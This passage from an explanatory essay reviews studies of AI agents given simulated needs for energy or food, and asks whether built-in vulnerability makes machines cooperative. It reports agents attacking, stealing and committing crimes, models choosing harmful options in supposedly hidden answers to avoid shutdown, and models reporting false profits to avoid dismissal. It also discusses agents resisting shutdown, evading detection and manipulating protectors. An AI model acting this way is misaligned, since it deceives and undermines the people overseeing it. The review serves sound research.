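| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The percentages are consistent with six trials per condition. If so, the number of trials in which GPT-4o attacked fell from five to one, which is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, because they became rarer when the model could treat the situation as a game. But the rules about energy and death were the same in both prompts, and the word "game" may simply have led the model to imitate a different kind of human writing.

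Another of their tests counts against a general survival instinct. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that entering the zone would soon kill them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time, though GPT-4o did so in only a third of trials.

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied how much food 16 agents used each turn in a similar grid world. All of the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model. They made 11 or 12 trades when each agent used two units a turn, 29 when it used five, and 8 when it used seven. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate pressure produces the most cooperation. However, the harshest run ended after 20 turns instead of 60 because the agents died so quickly. It had 0.40 trades per turn, not far below the 0.48 in the run with the most trades, so the agents may have been just as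 willing to trade but had less time. Most settings had only one run. At every level of pressure, agents attacked one another at least twice as often as they traded.

### A robot that has to eat

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot that needs food, as humans do. The robot lives in an isolated town with its owner and another human character, and language models control all three. Each character starts with 15 units of food and gets no more. Each has to eat three units a day to stay healthy, so the food could last everyone five days. The robot's prompt describes avoiding death as its top priority and mentions that it is able to steal.

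Over three runs with each model, robots controlled by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 ethical violations a run, mostly spying on the other characters. DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini averaged fewer than one, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo had none. No robot stole food in these runs.

Rivalry over food does not explain the deaths, because the robots still had between 8 and 12 units of food left when they died. They survived for an average of one to three days, depending on the model. The human characters also starved while they still had food. The agents did not feel hunger, which would normally prompt a person to eat.

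Chen and colleagues then gave the robot no food, its owner 10 units and the other character 100. They collected ten first-day plans from each model. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts, and o4-mini's contained two thefts. When the researchers added an instruction to behave ethically, the violations disappeared. These were plans, not completed acts, but they illustrate how a shared need could give a robot a reason to steal, since a robot that doesn't eat has no use for its owner's food.

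### Newer models in a longer simulation

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the three 2025 studies, and nobody appears to have repeated those experiments on models from 2026. The closest substitute is Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, from May 2026. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, describes Emergence AI as a start-up that makes AI for businesses. The company created five simulated towns with ten agents each and ran them for about two weeks. The agents had to earn energy to stay alive, and they could steal and commit arson, although the rules prohibited both.

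In the town where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten survived and none committed a crime. Gemini 3 Flash's agents committed 683 crimes. Grok 4.1 Fast's town collapsed after about four days and 183 crimes. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two, but they neglected to keep themselves alive and all died within a week. In a town with mixed models, seven agents died, and the Claude agents committed crimes too.

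Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the broad outcome was the same each time, but these figures come from one run. The agents in every town had the same need for energy, so that need alone cannot explain why only some towns were peaceful. What the Claude agents did in the mixed town suggests that an agent's neighbours also affect how it behaves.

### Is a line in a prompt a real need?

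An agent that runs out of energy in one of these worlds loses nothing outside it. The model's weights remain on a server, and the same model can start the next run unharmed. The electricity that powers its chips doesn't depend on how much simulated energy the agent has. Hansen and colleagues say they use "survival" only as an analogy.

These simulations also lack the selection that made the microbe experiments informative. A language model that starves in a simulated town goes into the next run with the same weights. So the simulations can't test Lo and Zhao's prediction that dependence on human repair would make helpful AI lineages more common over many generations.

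The agents must have got their habits before the experiments began. Masumori and Ikegami think the habits came from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. That writing describes both people who kill for food and people who share their last meal, so a small change of wording might make a model imitate one instead of the other. Developers' later training may also contribute. Claude models were unusually restrained in DECIDE-SIM, the Sugarscape study and their own town in Emergence World, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents attacked one another dozens of times in most of Pasichnyk's runs. Restraint in one simulation is therefore weak evidence of a lasting disposition to cooperate.

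A model can give opposite answers about the same threat, depending on whether it is told that users will see them. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, mostly from 2025, on 1,000 scenarios in which acting ethically might get the AI shut down. They asked each model for one choice to show users and another, supposedly hidden, that would guide its behaviour. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful option in 0.9 per cent of its public answers and 92.7 per cent of its hidden ones. Claude Opus 4.1 chose it in 1.5 per cent of its public answers and 2.9 per cent of its hidden ones, and refused to choose in about a third of cases. Asking for hidden thoughts may itself encourage a model to write as if it were scheming, so it is hard to know whether either answer reveals a drive to survive.

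Agents can still do real harm when the need they act on is fictional. If a model controlled an actual power grid, a sentence in its prompt could lead to patients' deaths, even if the model had no use for the electricity. In another test by Lu and colleagues, four models prepared accounts for a simulated company after a warning that continued losses would get them dismissed. All four reported accurately in profitable years. By the third year of losses, each of them reported false profits in 40 to 80 per cent of its runs. The test doesn't show whether this came from fear of dismissal or a more general reluctance to report bad news, but the false accounts would mislead investors either way.

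An agent that paid its own bills would come closer to real dependence. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes one that holds its own money and buys its own computing power. It supports itself if its expected income at least covers what it spends on running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. If its income fell short for long enough, it could no longer pay for the computing it runs on. Such an agent would need customers, and they might need its work. Whoever ran its server could still shut it down, however much money it had.

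### What an instructed goal can change

The main finding of the Energy Society does not depend on whether the agents' need is real. The two conditions had the same models, rules and need for energy, and differed only in the goal. Although all the agents needed energy, some never gave any away and others gave so much that they shut down. Real AI systems that share a limited supply of computing power might likewise compete or help each other, depending partly on the goals people give them.

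But a goal in a prompt doesn't guarantee cooperation, even when agents lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model complete tasks using information that other copies held. An agent that sent information still had it afterwards. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. Copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent.

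Yadav and colleagues then automated each half of the exchange separately. When the program answered every request for information, o3's agents reached 95 per cent, so they could do the tasks. They reached 15 per cent when the program made all the requests and they only had to answer, because they failed to pass on information they could have sent without losing anything. A small bonus for each truthful answer made models with this problem share more.

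## Artificial agents built to feel another's need

A language model is no worse off when its character runs out of energy in a simulated town. Some researchers want to build machines whose own internal condition could deteriorate, and then to link that condition to people's. Such a machine would have a built-in stake in our condition, whether or not it needed our air, food or labour.

### Machines with something to lose

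Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made the first half of this proposal in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the regulation of a body's internal states within a range compatible with life. For example, when a person's core temperature drops below its normal level of about 37 °C, the person shivers, feels cold and looks for a coat. Man and Damasio think that feelings such as cold and hunger express the body's state and help to regulate behaviour. A machine with a similar process might acquire a motive of its own and, in some sense, care about what it does. They suggest soft materials for its body, and ScienceAlert quotes them as starting the design by "introducing vulnerability" instead of adding armour.

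A machine like this would have a reason to look after itself, but not yet anyone else. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, propose AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. They object that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing sympathy, which a human sociopath can also do. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (2026), Damasio explains that an empathic AI of this kind would have to act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

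Crable also describes a version in which undesired actions would destabilise the variables that represent the machine's health, and good actions would stabilise them. Damasio has a US patent on the idea. This version would tie the machine's health to its designers' opinion of its conduct rather than to another person's need.

### One agent with all the food

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the combination in simple simulations. They took the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. In the simulation, one agent holds the food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who can't get any. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of turning low at each step, and it stays low until the agent eats.

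The agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its reward depends on its drive, *D*, which measures how far its internal state is from the one it prefers:

reward = *β* × (*D* before the step − *D* after it)

Here *β* is a constant that sets the scale. With the values that Yoshida and Man chose, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so a hungry agent that eats lowers its drive by about 2.94. In two of the four conditions, the partner's drive also counts:

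*D* = *D_own* + *wD_partner*

The weight *w* was 0.5 in all the tests. Yoshida and Man trained agents 20 times in each condition.

| Condition | Agent sees the partner's energy | Partner's deficit adds to the agent's drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passed food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, needed or not |
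| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner needed it |

A short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the agent is well fed and its partner is hungry. Passing the food exposes the agent to a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. The partner's drive falls by 2.94, and the agent counts half of this, 1.47, as its own gain, for a net gain of 1.18. Without the coupling, it only loses the 0.29. If both are hungry, the agent gains 2.94 by eating and only 1.47 by passing, so it feeds itself first. This is Roberts's rule again, with *w* as the stake. A well-fed agent that looks one step ahead would share at any weight above 0.1.

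The two agents also shared a fate, since the simulation ended for both if either stayed hungry for ten steps. Agents without the coupling still let their partners starve, probably because they were rewarded only for improvement. A well-fed agent has almost no reward left to lose when the simulation stops.

Yoshida and Man also found in two larger worlds that an agent helped only when its partner's deficit entered its own drive. In one, the agent had to carry food along a row of five squares to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and at each step either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Each agent in the field might later need the other's help, but that possibility alone did not lead them to help.

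The agents were too short-sighted for this last result to be fair evidence against Butler. In the learning algorithm, each step of delay cut a reward's value by 1 per cent, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so keeping a partner alive as insurance was worth almost nothing, even though that partner could have saved the agent's life.

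### How much of the result is built in

The experiment partly assumes what it produces. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man's earlier version, describes the coupling as a term in the individual's reward function. Once a partner's hunger reduces an agent's reward, a reward-seeking algorithm will tend to learn to feed the partner. The coupling weight plays much the same role as care in Mohseni's bargaining model, and the experimenters chose its value. The failures in the first simulation were also predictable, because eating was always the best choice for an agent rewarded only for keeping its own energy high, whatever information it had about its partner.

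Even so, the results suggest that a machine with needs of its own would not care about others just because it knew what need was like. These agents all had needs, and half of the conditions produced no sharing. Understanding another's need does not seem to be enough either, which matters for language models because they have absorbed a great deal of human writing about suffering. Knowledge did make a difference once the agents had a motive, because those that could see their partner's energy wasted less food.

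Yoshida and Man did not test an agent that had no needs of its own and was driven only by its partner's deficit. Such an agent would presumably have passed the food every time. If so, coupling the agent's drive to its partner's need is enough to produce the help, and it isn't clear why the machine should also be vulnerable.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) argues that coupling is more than a social reward under another name. Sanyal built a smaller agent that follows written equations instead of learning and chooses actions only by predicting its own internal state. A partner's distress can affect its choices only by disturbing that state. In a one-step test, the agent started with 0.55 units of energy and its partner with 0.20. Without coupling, the agent ate the food, and they finished with 0.79 and 0.19. With a coupling weight of 0.95, it passed the food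 to its partner, and they finished with 0.54 and 0.44. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal cut the coupling or when it received a false signal of its partner's energy.

The distinction seems thinner than Sanyal suggests. The coupled distress is one of the four quantities in the agent's score, so a hungry partner lowers the score directly. Deleting an ordinary reward for the partner's welfare would also have stopped the helping. Sanyal does show more clearly when coupling works. In the one-step test, the agent could have used the food itself, and it shared only at coupling weights above about 0.91. In a longer test where it had to fetch the food, a weight of 0.25 was enough when living used little energy, but no weight up to 1 saved the partner in the time available when living used more. Something similar may hold for animals, since the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*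 (2025) cites a study in which a negative energy balance hindered helping.

Some proponents think designers need not build in coupling by hand. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that a machine that can die and plans far ahead will try to keep its future options open. Other agents can add to those options, so the machine has a reason to protect those agents. It may come to treat a reliable partner as part of itself, because the boundary between itself and its surroundings depends on what it can predict and coordinate with.

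They cite the food-sharing experiment in support, but in that experiment, agents with only their own needs let their partners die. They also cite an agent that seeks as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. It gave up some freedom so that a simulated pet could move around more, but only when its designers counted the pet's states along with its own. Neither experiment has an agent that comes to care for another simply because it is vulnerable. A fair test would need agents that plan much further ahead than Yoshida and Man's. And if the agents protected others only because those others were useful, they would stop once the others were no longer useful. The idea that a machine might absorb a partner into its sense of self avoids this problem but is still untested.

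### Reading need in a different body

Yoshida and Man's simulated agents had direct access to their partner's energy level. Real creatures have to infer this from a face or a cry, so in a further experiment each agent displayed an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers calculated from its energy with a fixed formula. The agent with the food could observe its own energy and expression, and it learned to infer energy from expression. It then used what it had learned to estimate its partner's energy from its partner's expression.

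The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents stayed alive in the row of five squares, over 20 runs.

| What the agent did with the inferred need | After learning to read expressions | Without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Only observed it | 342 | 295 |
| Was affected by it | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

An agent that started at its preferred energy level would have starved in about 333 steps without food, so the agents that only observed the need probably gave little or no help. Learning to read expressions clearly improved the results only for agents that both observed the need and were affected by it. Agents that never learned to read expressions still helped somewhat when they were affected by whatever they inferred. Yoshida and Man can't yet explain this, though they suspect it has to do with energy being a continuous quantity in this world.

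The method works because the same formula generates both agents' expressions. Yoshida and Man justify this by pointing out that animals of the same species show their feelings in similar ways. No such formula links a person to a data centre. A data centre short of power might slow its processors, while a hungry person might become irritable, and experiencing the first would not help a machine recognise the second. Even where both have the same kind of state, the range each can tolerate may differ. A core temperature of 40 °C is a high fever in a person but cool for a processor, so a machine that judged a patient by its own temperature range would miss the fever.

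An AI with a different body can't use this shortcut, but it could still learn to recognise human needs. Vets learn to recognise pain in cats, and an AI could learn the signs of human illness from medical records or ask people how they feel. Its own needs would then contribute nothing to its understanding of ours. This weakens the case for vulnerability in machines very unlike people, where the question matters most to us. Vulnerability doesn't help such a machine recognise human need, and the coupling could motivate it to help even if it weren't vulnerable.

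In seven responses (about 8 per cent) to the survey *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, people wanted a robot that understood human feelings but had none of its own.

### A need is also something to defend

A machine that acts to keep itself running has a reason to resist being switched off. An agent that gives its partner's deficit a weight of 0.5, relative to its own, would accept shutdown only if this spared the partner more than twice as much as the agent lost. A higher weight would make it more willing, but its own need would still give it a reason to resist.

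Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent with a motive to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but they argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be easier to correct because it shares some of our priorities. They also expect a mortal agent to learn caution from direct experience of damage it couldn't undo, which could make it wary of drastic gambles. However, it might regard its own shutdown as the most irreversible event. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to avoid detection, and the same would be true of an AI that had learned to fear damage.

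*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes the opposite, an AI with no interest in its own survival. Such an AI would lose one selfish reason to deceive people. The paper suggests that further training might remove self-preservation if, as Masumori and Ikegami also think, today's models learned it from human writing. Training would also have to deal with a less selfish reason to resist being switched off, since an AI that is off can't finish its task.

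It is hard to know how strong a drive for survival AI models already have, if any. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found two relevant studies and judged their evidence of self-preservation consistent but weak. One study put 16 models in scenarios where they faced replacement or shutdown. Some acted harmfully to prevent this, but the scenarios left them no other way to preserve their goals, and they sometimes reasoned about the organisation's good rather than their own. Neither study looked for less obvious strategies, such as hiding abilities or gathering resources. An engineer who gave a model needs would therefore be adding a drive for survival when nobody can yet measure well any drive the model already has.

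### Relieving the signal instead of the person

An agent that has to infer someone's need tries to reduce its own estimate of that need. In Yoshida and Man's simulation, only food could change the partner's expression, so the estimate and the need fell together. A care robot could sedate a patient, coax a smile out of her or turn its camera away, and each might relieve the robot's distress without meeting her need. People sometimes relieve their own distress in a similar way, by crossing the street when they see a beggar. This is some evidence that the problem would remain even in a machine that truly felt something.

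Needs could also give a machine a reason to manage the people who meet those needs. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, simulated an agent whose health can only decline. In each encounter, a partner makes a request, which the agent can answer or refuse. The agent can also appeal for protection by stressing its vulnerability or, if it answers, by proposing an exchange. The partner then either protects it from further damage for that round or leaves it exposed. The agent's only goal is to prolong its life, and it has up to 60 encounters to learn how.

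The agents learned to use whichever appeal suited the partner's way of speaking. In two groups of 200, the right appeal raised the chance of protection by 34 and 33 percentage points over the wrong one. Agents that adapted to their partners lived about 5 to 6 per cent longer than those that ignored differences between partners. When a partner reacted unusually, the agents also learned that partner's habits.

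The agents weren't deceiving their partners, since they really were in decline and could only choose between honest ways of asking. The partners followed scripts, so the experiment can't show how people would respond. The agents' goal gave no weight to the partner's interests, so a similar agent that could invent its own appeals would have a reason to exaggerate whenever that brought more protection. Coupling might restrain such an agent by making the partner's losses count, but Chen and Chen's agents had no coupling.

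### If the machine could suffer

There is little reason to think that the food-sharing agents suffer. Each has a small neural network and a single number for its energy, and Sanyal says that the results are not evidence of empathy or consciousness. Man and Damasio, by contrast, want machines with equivalents to feeling, and the closer they came to succeeding, the more it would matter how those machines felt.

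The review *Artificial consciousness* reports a proposal to halt research on artificial consciousness until 2050 because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. It also describes a possible reply, that engineers could build a conscious system whose experience resembled Buddhist meditation and involved little suffering. Such a design is hard to reconcile with the plan to make machines kind through distress, because a machine that stayed perfectly calm about its own troubles might also stay calm about ours.

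Engineers would not need to create machines that can suffer if a signal can make a machine help without it feeling anything. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature without feeling cold, and the food-sharing agents probably work in much the same way. If helping requires feeling, a machine would need to be capable of pain to be kind to people, and people might reasonably hesitate to switch it off even if it became dangerous.
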